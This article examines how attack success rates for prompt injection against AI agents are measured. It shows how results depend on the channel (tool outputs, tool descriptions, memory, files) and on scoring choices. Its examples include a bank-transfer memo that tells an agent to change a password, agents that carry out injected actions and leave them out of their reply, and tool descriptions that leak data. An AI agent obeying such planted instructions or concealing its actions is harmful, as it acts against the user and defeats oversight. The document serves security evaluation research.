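# Attack success rate for language-model agents: one-channel tests, per-target maxima and lower bounds

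## What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of an attacker's goals that count as achieved in a test of a system. Researchers first used it for neural networks that misread slightly altered inputs. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) recount in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that it was then adopted in the study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It is now also the usual measure for language-model agents, which act through software tools as well as write. Developers quote it when they compare models or announce a defence. Two people can run honest tests on the same agent and report very different rates because they have counted different things.

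### Agents, prompt injection and channels

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, search the web, move money or run code. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, a loop called ReAct. The user sets a task. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, and the result (the "observation") is added to the model's context, the text it works from. At every step, the model chooses its next action from a context that holds the user's task and all the actions and observations so far. The loop ends when the model writes a final response. The user sees only this response, not the tool calls and observations that led to it.

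An agent receives the user's request and the tool's reply as text in one context, and models do not reliably distinguish text they should obey from text they should only read. In a prompt injection attack, a third party tries to exploit this weakness by putting instructions for the agent into that context. Many papers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the hostile text.

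The payload is the attacker's text, and the channel is the route by which it reaches the agent. Many papers call the channel the "surface". The same payload can travel by several channels, and different people can write to each one.

| Channel | What the agent reads there | Who can ordinarily write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The request itself | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in |
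| Tool description | A plain-language account of what a tool does, which the model reads before it picks a tool | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool |
| Tool output | Whatever the tool returns | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on, such as the sender of an email |
| Retrieved document | A web page, or an entry in a searchable collection | The page's author, or anyone who can add to the collection |
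| File | Working documents, scripts, configuration | The user, colleagues, and the authors of any package the user installed |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | The agent, and so at second hand anyone whose text it read before |

The table's rows overlap. Lee and colleagues class emails, search results and uploaded documents as tool observations, so a published rate for "tool output" may cover three or four rows. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) separates a tool's output from its description and mentions other routes, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and non-text inputs. Files are probably the broadest row. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and resources for a particular kind of work. A skill can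 come with helper scripts, configuration, a memory store and a document collection, none of which the user wrote. Many of the benchmark's attacks combine two such places, for example by altering the skill's guidance so that it sends the agent to a doctored local file.

Attackers' access varies between deployments, so a security test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can write to, and what resources they have. In the standard threat model for prompt injection, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the attacker controls only the content that tools return and has no access to the system prompt or tool definitions. This model suits an agent whose tools all come from its operator, but it fits less well when an agent loads tools from outside suppliers, because each supplier writes its own tool descriptions.

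### From a planted instruction to a counted success

One example is a banking assistant, a setting that Lee and colleagues also use. An attacker who wants to take over a customer's account sends the customer a tiny payment and puts the payload in the reference field, an instruction to change the account password to one the attacker knows. The bank stores the record like any other, and nothing else happens yet.

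Some days later the customer asks the assistant what he spent in March. The agent calls the tool that lists transactions, and the list includes the attacker's reference line, so the payload is now in the context. If the model treats the line as data, it adds up the amounts and answers. If it follows the line as an instruction, it next calls the tool that changes passwords, and the software runs the call. The agent may then still give the customer the correct total.

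Something must now decide whether the attack worked. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 and that several of the studies discussed here build on, does this with code. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task, in this example the March total with the password change, and each injection task has its own check. The check, as Sakib and colleagues describe it, works from the state of the simulated environment after the run and from the record of tool calls. If the attacker's goal came about, the case scores 1, and otherwise 0. The rate is then the sum of the scores over the number of cases:

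ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N, where each y is 0 or 1.

Lee and colleagues run all 949 pairs in AgentDojo, across four suites of tasks: banking, the chat service Slack, travel, and office work ("workspace"). A hundred successes would give an ASR of 10.5%.

### Choices inside the fraction

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that ASR normally counts goals rather than attacks, and that studies differ in how they score repeated attempts at one goal. Some allow only one attempt, while others count the goal as achieved if any attempt works, which can raise the rate a great deal with no change in the system under test. Some studies count responses instead. Maple and colleagues, for example, divide the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated. If eleven attacks each try the same goal once and one succeeds, the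 rate is 9.1% by responses and 100% by goals. AgentDojo counts pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, so a goal that a model always carries out adds one success for every user task paired with it.

The average ASR also depends on how the suites are weighted. Sakib and colleagues gave the four suites equal weight and found a mean ASR of 37.5% over 13 models for payloads in tool output, with suite averages ranging from 10.2% in workspace to 58.2% in Slack. Weighting the same suite averages by the pair counts that Lee and colleagues report lowers the mean to about 25%, because 560 of the 949 pairs belong to the workspace suite.

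The ASR also depends on how success is judged. Jin and colleagues give each of their 155 cases a script that looks for particular evidence in the files and logs a run leaves behind. To check the scripts, they gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the complete records of three agent set-ups without the scripts' verdicts, and had it decide whether the unsafe behaviour had occurred. The two methods agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of cases. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, the scripts recorded 69 successes (an ASR of 44.5%) and GPT-5.5 recorded 66 (42.6%). The methods disagreed on 11 cases, of which only the scripts counted seven as successes and only GPT-5.5 counted the other four. These disagreements have little effect on the overall rate, but they matter more to anyone who wants to know which cases an agent fails.

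Judging attacks on chat systems is harder because evaluators must also decide what counts as success. Some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt at the request, and some require that the harmful request be fulfilled. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates in the original papers on the attacks they used, and they attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition. The problem is smaller for agents, because an evaluator can check whether a password has changed, for example. But Lee and colleagues' formal definition requires only that some tool call serve the injected task, and a call can do so without completing the task.

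Researchers can also choose the denominator. Jin and colleagues report ASR over all 155 cases and, separately, over only those cases in which the agent fully completed the user's own task. The second figure is useful partly because users whose task was completed have less reason to check for signs of an attack. The table shows five of their nine set-ups. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are coding agents from Anthropic and Google, and MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 are models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

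| Agent and model | ASR, all 155 cases | ASR, user's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 24.2% (15 of 62) |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 44.4% (12 of 27) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 34.8% (23 of 66) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.3% (24 of 61) |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 53.6% (30 of 56) |

The restriction raises some rates and lowers others. In Codex, GPT-5.5 looks more exposed than MiniMax-M2.7 in the first column but less exposed in the second. The second column is a poor basis for ranking, because MiniMax-M2.7 completed only 27 tasks and each agent's figure is based on a different set of cases. Worse, the attack itself affects which cases are included. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of tasks in their clean versions and 31.7% under attack. For measuring attacks that leave the user's work intact, a third figure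 from the same counts might be more useful. For Opus 4.6, it is 15 such successes out of all 155 cases, or 9.7%.

None of these versions of the rate distinguishes a password change that the assistant reports from one it omits from its answer. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, an ICML 2026 paper, makes this distinction by dividing ASR into a covert success rate, for successes that leave no trace in the final reply, and an overt success rate, for successes that the user could detect from it. Lee and colleagues define the same two measures more fully. For each run, s is 1 if the injected task succeeded, and a is 1 if the final response reveals it. The covert rate is the share of all runs with s = 1 and a = 0, and the overt rate is the share with s = 1 and a = 1, so the two add up to the ASR.

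AgentDojo's code can supply s but not a, because a reply may disclose the action in a paraphrase, so Lee and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, for that mark. GPT-4o labels a success overt when the reply mentions something that only the injection introduced (the attacker's account number, for instance), describes an action outside the user's request, or presents the injected task as an extra step. Among the 2,087 successful runs they examined, the agent stopped straight after the injected action in 70.92% of the overt ones and returned to the user's task before stopping in 67.70% of the covert ones. They suggest that the final response tends to summarise whatever the agent did last, which would make concealment largely a by-product of the loop. An attacker can still encourage concealment. The ICML paper reports an attack designed to do so that reached a covert rate of 33.7% on the model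 Qwen3-235B, 3.3 percentage points above the strongest earlier attack.

The split's usefulness depends on whether the user can still limit the harm after learning of it. A customer who reads that his password has changed can call the bank, but one who reads that his savings have been sent abroad may be too late to recover them.

### What the rate estimates

Any of these choices can be reasonable for some purpose, but problems arise when someone compares two rates based on different choices. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when such comparisons are meaningful, and begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. These percentages directly describe the patients in the trial, but applying them to future patients requires inference. They then serve as estimates of the survival probabilities in the wider population,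 which are the estimands. Whether the treatment is superior is a further judgement that depends on whether three-year survival is the outcome that matters and how one weighs side effects and cost.

An ASR has the same structure. The 949 simulated errands matter mainly as evidence of what an attacker could do to the system outside the simulation, and that quantity must be defined before anyone can estimate it.

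Chouldechova and colleagues define attack success rate using a probabilistic threat model, (s, 𝒟, 𝒞). The success criterion, s, is an ideal rule that determines, for any response, whether the attacker achieved the goal. (Lee and colleagues use the same letter for the score on a single run.) 𝒟 is the distribution of the attacker's possible goals, including how often each comes up. 𝒞 is the set of conditions that govern the attack, such as constraints, resources and information. Together with a rule for combining several attempts on one goal, these define the estimand α, the probability that an attacker working under 𝒞 achieves a goal drawn from 𝒟, according to s.

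In a real test, the script or language-model judge stands in for s, the benchmark's list of tasks for 𝒟, and the experimental protocol for 𝒞. The two averages above use different task distributions, so they give different values of α. Weighting the four suites equally corresponds to an attacker who targets each kind of work equally often, while pooling the 949 pairs corresponds to one who directs 59% of attacks at workspace tasks. There is little reason to think either matches real attackers, because nobody has sampled their goals.

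Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure, are worth comparing for the claim at hand, and if each rate measures its estimand. These requirements are called conceptual coherence and measurement validity, respectively.

One example of a failure of coherence comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each harmful prompt, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and used a scoring model to pick the best one for the judge. For the rival, they drew one response per prompt. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different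 quantities, as if a trial had compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A larger sample would estimate each quantity more precisely but wouldn't make them comparable.

Measurements can be invalid even when their estimands match. Chu and colleagues built a set of 160 prompts, each meant to request something that providers' usage policies forbid. They reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one for which compliance would clearly violate it, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly harmless. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. A judge that errs more often on one system than on another also undermines validity. Precision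 doesn't guarantee validity either, since, as Chouldechova and colleagues remark, one could define unsafe output as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it flawlessly.

These requirements are demanding, and much security testing doesn't need to meet them. A single successful injection proves that the injection is possible, and a developer can fix the vulnerability without measuring a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such testing from their argument. They object to using success rates to judge which system is safer or which attack is better.

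### Why the channel belongs to the estimand

Their running example is jailbreaking, where the attacker works through the prompt and the choice of channel does not come up. It does come up with agents, and it fits naturally in 𝒞, because which parts of the context an attacker can write to is a constraint on the attacker. Let 𝒞₁ stand for an attacker who can write only to what tools return, and 𝒞₂ for one who can write only to tool descriptions. Even with the same success criterion and goals, α(s, 𝒟, 𝒞₁) and α(s, 𝒟, 𝒞₂) are different quantities, though they may happen to have the same value.

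For some models the values are far apart. Sakib and colleagues used matched AgentDojo tasks and placed a byte-identical payload in either the return value or the description of a tool the attacker controlled. They kept the user task, the attacker's goal and the success check the same. Averaged over the four suites, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 54.9% of cases when the payload was in the return value and 6.8% when it was in the description. These figures estimate two different α values, so neither is a faulty measurement of the other, and their average is not the model's "true" vulnerability.

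Comparing rates across channels is legitimate when the channel is what is being studied, as in that experiment. It is a mistake to rank two models when one was tested through tool outputs and the other through tool descriptions. A more common mistake is to test both models through the same single channel and then draw a conclusion about attackers who can use others. Two rates from tool-output tests can support a claim about attackers who are confined to tool outputs, if the rest of the measurement is sound. But buyers and developers usually want to know about an attacker who will use whatever the deployment leaves open. For that attacker, 𝒞 includes every writable channel and the freedom to choose among them, and a test on one channel runs none of the attacks on the others.

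## Testing through one channel, and how much the rate changes with the channel

### The convention and the reasons for it

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) for agents come from tests in which the payload always arrives in a tool's output. Sakib and colleagues report that benchmarks and defence papers commonly poison one fixed channel and give one ASR per model. AgentDojo, the standard example, has simulated accounts and websites with places set aside for the attacker's text. The agent reads that text when it calls a tool that returns the surrounding data. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 of these places: two customer reviews, an email, two calendar entries, two web pages, three shared documents, two local files and the memo field of an incoming bank transfer.

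Testers have sensible reasons for using one channel. If two models receive the same payload in the same place, any difference between their rates comes from the models or from chance, so a tester can compare a new model with one from two years ago. Extra channels also cost money. Running AgentDojo's 949 pairs on 13 models takes 12,337 runs per channel, and each run is a whole multi-step task. It is also easy to picture an attacker using the channel they choose, since anyone can post a hotel review or send someone a small payment, whereas very few people can rewrite the description of a bank's tools.

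The convention of testing only through tool outputs leaves out everything else the agent reads, most obviously tool descriptions. An agent reads these at every turn, including before its first tool call, so a payload in a description reaches the model even if the user's task never needs that tool.

This gap has grown with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that under MCP the client software copies each tool's name and description into the system prompt, so the supplier's text appears alongside the operator's instructions. The benchmark has 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. The attacker runs a malicious tool server and can write tool names, descriptions, parameters and responses, as well as plant text in databases that legitimate tools search.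 In one type of attack, a tool has a parameter it doesn't need, such as the name of the agent's underlying model, and the agent leaks the information by filling it in. A test that places attacks only in tool outputs can't include this type, because the leak happens before the tool returns anything.

Zhang and colleagues report a peak attack success rate of 75.83%, so these other routes clearly work. But their benchmark is poorly suited to measuring how much the channel itself matters, because each type of attack has its own wording. For example, a fake error message in a tool's response differs from an advertising line in a tool's description in text and purpose as well as place.

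### Matched payloads

To isolate the effect of the channel, an experimenter has to put the same text in each channel. The clearest example of this matched-payload design is the comparison of tool outputs with tool descriptions by Sakib and colleagues. They ran 13 models from six developers at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word and so varies little between runs. They tested five of the models on 403 pairs of user task and attacker's goal in each channel and the other eight on 175, for a total of 3,415 attempts per channel and 6,830 in all.

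The comparison concerns an attacker who supplies one of the agent's tools, so it is less relevant to an attacker who can only email the user.

The two conditions use the same text but differ in other ways. The model reads a description repeatedly while it is still deciding what to do, but it reads an output only after it has called the tool. The wording may also suit one place better than the other. The payload in this study presents the attacker's goal as a step that the agent must complete before using the tool. In a description, that reads like an odd usage note, but at the end of an output it arrives after the tool has already run. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one text in two places, and a text written for outputs might change how the two success rates compare.

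Sakib and colleagues checked whether success through descriptions depended on a particular phrase. On a subset of models that were susceptible to that channel, the full payload succeeded 42.2% of the time. Versions with one component removed succeeded 46.7% to 58.3% of the time, and the bare instruction succeeded 21.7% of the time, so no single phrase was responsible. They did not run an independently written payload through both channels, a test they say is still needed.

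### Thirteen models, two channels

The figures people usually quote from this study come from the Slack suite alone. There, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal 96% of the time when the payload was in a tool's output and 4% when it was in a description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 20% of the time when the payload was in an output and 98% when it was in a description. The GPT-4.1 figures are based on 25 attempts per channel, and the Gemini figures on 105. Averages over the four suites are less extreme but show much the same pattern.

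| Model | ASR, payload in tool output | ASR, payload in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
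| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.4's result is the most worrying for anyone who follows the convention of testing only through tool outputs. It resisted all 403 attempts through that channel, but followed the same text almost a third of the time when it appeared in a description. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse on descriptions in every suite. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B did worse on outputs in every suite. Several others, including Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small, did worse on descriptions in some suites and on outputs in others.

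For most of the panel, the channel matters much less than for these extremes. Across the 52 combinations of model and suite, the output rate was more than ten points above the description rate in 22, more than ten points below it in 11, and within ten points of it in 19. An attacker who picks the better channel for each combination has a success rate 9.1 points higher on average than one who always uses outputs, and much of that gain comes from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

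### How the channel can account for 0% of the variance

According to the study's abstract, the channel alone accounts for 0% of the variation in outcomes, and the interaction of model and channel accounts for 16.7%. The channel still matters despite the 0%, because its effect depends on the model.

The calculation gives every attempt a score of 0 or 1. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between these scores and their overall average. One then sorts the attempts into groups, puts each group's average in place of its members' scores, and asks how much of the variation remains:

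share = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the score of attempt i, ȳ is the overall success rate, n_g is the number of attempts in group g, and ȳ_g is that group's success rate.

Sorting the attempts by channel gives two groups of 3,415. The rates and attempt counts that Sakib and colleagues publish imply 1,034 successes through outputs (30.3%) and 1,091 through descriptions (31.9%). Both rates are close to the overall 31.1%, so channel accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in scores. Weighting each model equally gives averages of 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. The pooled rates differ from these because the five models with 403 pairs, which include Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, count for more. Even a six-point gap would account for only about 0.4% of the variation, because scores of 0 and 1 vary so much within any group.

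The 0% is therefore an average over models whose results go in opposite directions, and it depends on which models are in the panel. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, outputs lead 43.5% to 27.7%.

Sorting the attempts into all 26 combinations of model and channel gives exactly 16.7%, but this includes the 6.5% that differences between models account for on their own. Subtracting that leaves about 10% for the interaction, which is the extent to which the channel's effect depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash alone accounts for roughly three-fifths of the interaction. The interaction is still far larger than the effect of the channel by itself, but it is smaller than the abstract suggests. Combinations of model and attacker's goal account for 34.4%, which again includes the separate effects of each, so the attacker's goal matters a great deal too.

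In the current version of the paper, Sakib and colleagues treat the decomposition as descriptive, because the outcomes are binary, and base their claim on a comparison of two logistic regressions. The first assumes that the channel shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model, while the second lets the shift differ between models, which takes 12 more parameters. If the shift were the same for every model, the test statistic would average about 12, but it was 1,036.4. The attempts aren't fully independent, because the same tasks and goals recur, so the tiny p-value deserves little weight. Even so, it is hard to see how any correction could make the results consistent with a common shift.

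A model's leaning may depend on the task rather than being a fixed trait. Sakib and colleagues also ran four of the models through four simple scenarios of their own outside AgentDojo, 160 runs in all. Gemini 3 Flash again followed only descriptions (100% against 0% for outputs), and GPT-4.1 again leaned towards outputs (100% against 50% for descriptions). Llama 3.3 70B switched to favouring descriptions (75% against 25% for outputs). This evidence is thin, because there were only four scenarios, each repeated five times at temperature zero.

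### The user's message as a reference point

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used matched payloads to compare the tool channel with the user's own message. They tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases of three kinds. The payload was in a tool's description in 50 cases and in a tool's output in 24. In the other 24, one tool's description contained an instruction about a different tool. They classed five of the models as "agent-native" because the developers advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of training in their documentation, and classed the other five as general-purpose.

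Their measure for a model M, the Safety Asymmetry Score, is a difference between two single-channel rates:

SAS(M) = ASR_tool(M) − ASR_chat(M)

A positive score means the model follows the text more often when it comes from a tool than from the user. The agent-native models averaged +16.5 points and the general-purpose models averaged −12.2. One possible explanation is that training a model to be an agent teaches it to trust tools more than people.

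That conclusion would be wrong, or at least premature, because the conditions differed in more than the channel. In the tool condition, the model had tools, and a script checked whether it had made the attacker's call. In the chat condition, it had no tools and could only agree in words, and a language model judged most of the replies. Syed and Yasaei therefore added a control that again put the payload in the user's message, but gave the model the same tools as the tool condition and used the same script to check its calls.

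With tools available, the agent-native models followed the user-message payload 52.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% without tools, and the general-purpose models followed it 77.7% of the time, compared with 54.0%. The agent-native group's score fell from +16.5 to −11.6, and the general-purpose group's from −12.2 to −35.8. Qwen3 Next 80B changed the most. It complied with 16.0% of the payloads without tools and 83.7% with them, and its score fell from +25.5 to −42.2.

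Both groups follow an instruction less often when it comes from a tool. It is less clear whether this drop is smaller for agent-native models. Their corrected scores run from +10.5 (GPT-OSS 120B) to −42.2, so the 24-point difference between the two groups of five models is a rough estimate. Syed and Yasaei support it with a regression that accounts for variation between cases and models, but they tested only ten models.

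Other controls gave the expected results. With the same tools and no payload, no model made the attacker's call. When the payload was in the system message, the two groups followed it 49.7% and 56.5% of the time, compared with about 41% for the tool channel. When the poisoned description appeared as plain catalogue text for a tool the model couldn't call, success fell from 53.3% to 25.5% in the agent-native group and from 46.1% to 26.3% in the other group.

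Syed and Yasaei also looked for the difference between channels in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to distinguish prompts containing a malicious instruction from harmless prompts of similar length. At the deepest layer they examined, a classifier trained on user messages scored 50% on tool descriptions, which is chance, and one trained on tool descriptions scored 55% on user messages. The features that mark hostile text in one channel therefore do not carry over to the other, at least not in a form that such a simple classifier can detect.

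### Why two studies disagree about descriptions and outputs

Within the tool channel, Syed and Yasaei report that payloads in tool descriptions succeeded far more often than payloads in tool outputs. Agent-native models followed 53.3% of the payloads in descriptions and 6.7% of those in outputs, while general-purpose models followed 46.0% and 16.7%. Description payloads succeeded more often for nine of the ten models, all except Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the table of thirteen models above, output payloads succeeded more often for nine.

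The difference in models tested can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek V3 appear in both, and all three are more vulnerable through outputs in one study (DeepSeek V3 only slightly) and through descriptions in the other.

A better explanation is that Syed and Yasaei's comparison of descriptions with outputs isn't matched, although they describe the payload as the same. They match each case in a tool with the same payload in the user's message, but the 50 description cases and the 24 output cases differ from each other in wording and goals. The published figures show how much this matters, because adding back the corrected score for each kind of case gives the success rate of the same payloads in the user's message, with tools available.

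| Models | Cases | In the user's message | In the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native | Description (50) | 60.4% | 53.3% | −7.1 |
| Agent-native | Output (24) | 26.1% | 6.7% | −19.4 |
| General-purpose | Description (50) | 90.0% | 46.0% | −44.0 |
| General-purpose | Output (24) | 43.4% | 16.7% | −26.7 |

Even when the user supplies the text, the output cases succeed less than half as often as the description cases. For the general-purpose models, this lower starting rate accounts for most of the contrast. Moving the text out of the user's message lowers the success rate by 44.0 points in a description and 26.7 in an output, which is about half of the starting rate for descriptions and about three-fifths for outputs. For the agent-native models a real difference seems to remain, because descriptions keep nearly nine-tenths of their starting rate and outputs only about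 a quarter.

The studies also differ in other ways. In Syed and Yasaei's description cases, the poisoned tool never runs, and the attack succeeds by getting the model to call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. Their models had no system prompt and saw a generic catalogue of 16 tools. Such details can change success rates a lot even when the channel is the same. The same ten models had success rates of 16% to 73% on these description cases and 1.8% to 20.8% on cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions based on real MCP servers. The models ranked similarly on the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.62), but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.87.

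Both studies support the finding that the effect of moving a payload to another channel differs from model to model. The claims that descriptions are more dangerous and that the channel has no effect on average are less firm, because each is true of a particular set of models, texts and tasks and may not hold for others.

### Memory, and a rate that spans the whole scale

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports the widest gap between channels. DeepSeek Chat followed all eight payloads that came in a tool's output but none of the 24 that were already in its memory store. Wang put a unique string in each payload and tracked it through the run to distinguish agents that never received the payload from those that received it and did nothing. Every payload reached every model he tested.

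The samples are small, but chance can't explain a gap of that size, because the 95% intervals are roughly 0% to 14% and 68% to 100%. The cause is less clear, because the task changed along with the channel. In the memory scenario the agent had to summarise stored research notes and email them, while in the output scenario it was working from a web page or a database query. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live results, but another of his scenarios doesn't fit that idea well. One agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to memory, a second agent read the summary from there, and the attack succeeded in all eight runs with DeepSeek, perhaps because the first agent had rewritten the content.

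DeepSeek was also the only one of five models with such a split. GPT-4o mini followed every payload in all three scenarios, and the two Claude models followed none. GPT-5 mini followed none in memory or tool output and three of 20 in the relay. For the other four models, testing memory or tool output alone would have given the same result as testing both.

### Different places within tool output

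The study by Guo and colleagues is the most relevant to AgentDojo's convention, because nearly all of its channels would count as tool output in other studies. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and AgentDojo's domains, in which an agent works through many files, messages and pages. They put one fixed payload in 36 places, each time with one of 24 attacker's goals. Their ASR counts only the runs in which the agent read the payload.

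With AgentDojo's own material, GPT-4o followed payloads in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the suite the goal came from, and payloads in emails 19% to 36% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to payloads in shared documents and calendar entries. A benchmark whose only channel is "tool output" therefore averages over places where the success rate differs by a factor of about two, and its result depends partly on which places its designers chose.

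The study's headline result is that, in coding tasks, an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in a code or data file. This difference comes almost entirely from two of the seven goals, listing the file system and adding code vulnerable to SQL injection. For those two, the rates average about 71% in documentation and 22% in code and data files. For the other five, they average 2.1% and 2.6%, so documentation has no advantage. It makes some sense for an agent to look to documentation for instructions, but each coding task also opens with a request to look over the project, including any documentation, which may itself give those files authority.

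For comparison, Guo and colleagues put the same payload in a tool's description. GPT-5.4 then followed it at least 67% of the time for six of the seven goals, including several that never succeeded when the payload was in a README. This fits GPT-5.4's row in the table of thirteen models. Two teams, using different tasks and wording, have found the model much easier to attack through tool descriptions than through the content its tools return.

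The payload's position within a page or file can also affect the rate. In the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o followed payloads at the end 51.2% of the time and payloads at the start 39.5% of the time, but for GPT-5.4 in the coding tasks the difference was negligible (13.0% and 12.6%). The length of the user's task had a larger effect in the coding tasks, where the rate was 23.8% for single tasks and 10.7% for chains of four or five. The order in which the agent read the places made little difference in a separate set of 1,440 runs.

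For some recent models, the experiment shows little about how channels differ, because the payload hardly ever worked. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had average attack success rates of 0% to 2.6% in every domain, compared with 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. Rates this low don't show where a better payload would work. Better payloads do exist, since an attacker that Guo and colleagues trained had some success against GPT-5.4, while fixed templates had none.

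*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal, distinguishes where the attacker plants the payload from the route by which the agent reads it, meaning the kind of action and observation involved. The word "channel" tends to cover both. For instance, an agent might read text planted in a file by opening the file or by running a search command that prints a line from it. The benchmark again covers third-party attackers who can't change the system prompt or the user's message. The payload can go before, after or inside the existing text, or replace it. The benchmark classifies each of the agent's steps so that testers can compute a separate ASR for each route.

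Guo and colleagues calculate their rates only from runs in which the agent read the payload, so the rates can be higher than an attacker's chance of success when planting one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed payloads in the README and TODO files when it opened those files, but it opened them in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. An attacker who plants a payload in one of those two files will therefore succeed less than 5% of the time, however persuasive the payload is once read. For a deployed agent, a channel's success rate is the chance that the agent reads the payload there multiplied by the chance that it then complies, so the channel with the highest conditional rate may not be the one an attacker would choose.

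## The maximum over channels for each target

Some models are easier to attack through tool outputs and others through tool descriptions, so an attacker who can write to both does best by choosing the more effective channel for each target. That attacker's success rate is the per-target maximum. It is at least as high as the rate for the channel that works best on average, and no higher than the share of targets that can be successfully attacked through at least one channel. The gaps between these figures depend on the models in the test and on what the tester counts as a target.

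### Four rates in a fixed order

Number the targets from 1 to n, and let p(i, c) be the probability that an attack on target i through channel c succeeds. A target may be a model, a model on one suite of tasks, or a model on one task. The attack starts when the attacker plants the payload, so p(i, c) includes runs in which the agent never reads it. If target i doesn't offer channel c, p(i, c) is zero. Tasks differ in which channels they offer, and *INFUSE* picks the place for each payload at run time from those the task offers.

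The single-channel rate is the average over targets for one channel:

S(c) = (p(1, c) + p(2, c) + … + p(n, c)) / n

The best fixed channel, c*, is the one with the highest single-channel rate, and F is that rate:

F = S(c*) = max_c S(c)

The per-target maximum, M, is the average of each target's highest probability:

M = (max_c p(1, c) + max_c p(2, c) + … + max_c p(n, c)) / n

F and M are calculated from the same table of probabilities. To get F, a tester averages each channel's probabilities over the targets and then takes the largest average. To get M, the tester takes the largest probability for each target and then averages these maxima over the targets.

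For the union rate, suppose the attacker tries every channel once on each target, in separate runs. If u(i) is the probability that at least one of these runs succeeds on target i, then

U = (u(1) + u(2) + … + u(n)) / n

The four rates always come in the same order:

S(c) ≤ F ≤ M ≤ U

The inequality S(c) ≤ F holds because F is the largest single-channel rate. F ≤ M holds because p(i, c*) can't exceed the highest p(i, c) for any target i, so its average over targets can't exceed the average of those maxima. M ≤ U holds because at least one channel succeeds whenever a target's best channel does, so u(i) is at least as large as the highest p(i, c) for each target, and the same is true of the averages.

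U is also at most the sum of the single-channel rates, because the chance that at least one channel succeeds can't exceed the sum of the channels' separate chances. With k channels, that sum is at most k × F. If a tester tries two channels and the higher success rate is 3%, an attacker who can use either or both, with the same payloads and one try at each, will succeed at most 6% of the time.

### When the choice of channel gains nothing

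The attacker's gain from choosing a channel for each target is

M − F = average over i of [max_c p(i, c) − p(i, c*)]

No term in this average is negative, so F and M are equal only if every term is zero, which means that c* is the best channel, or tied for best, for every target. Conversely, if one channel is best or tied for best for every target, it also has the highest average, so F and M are equal.

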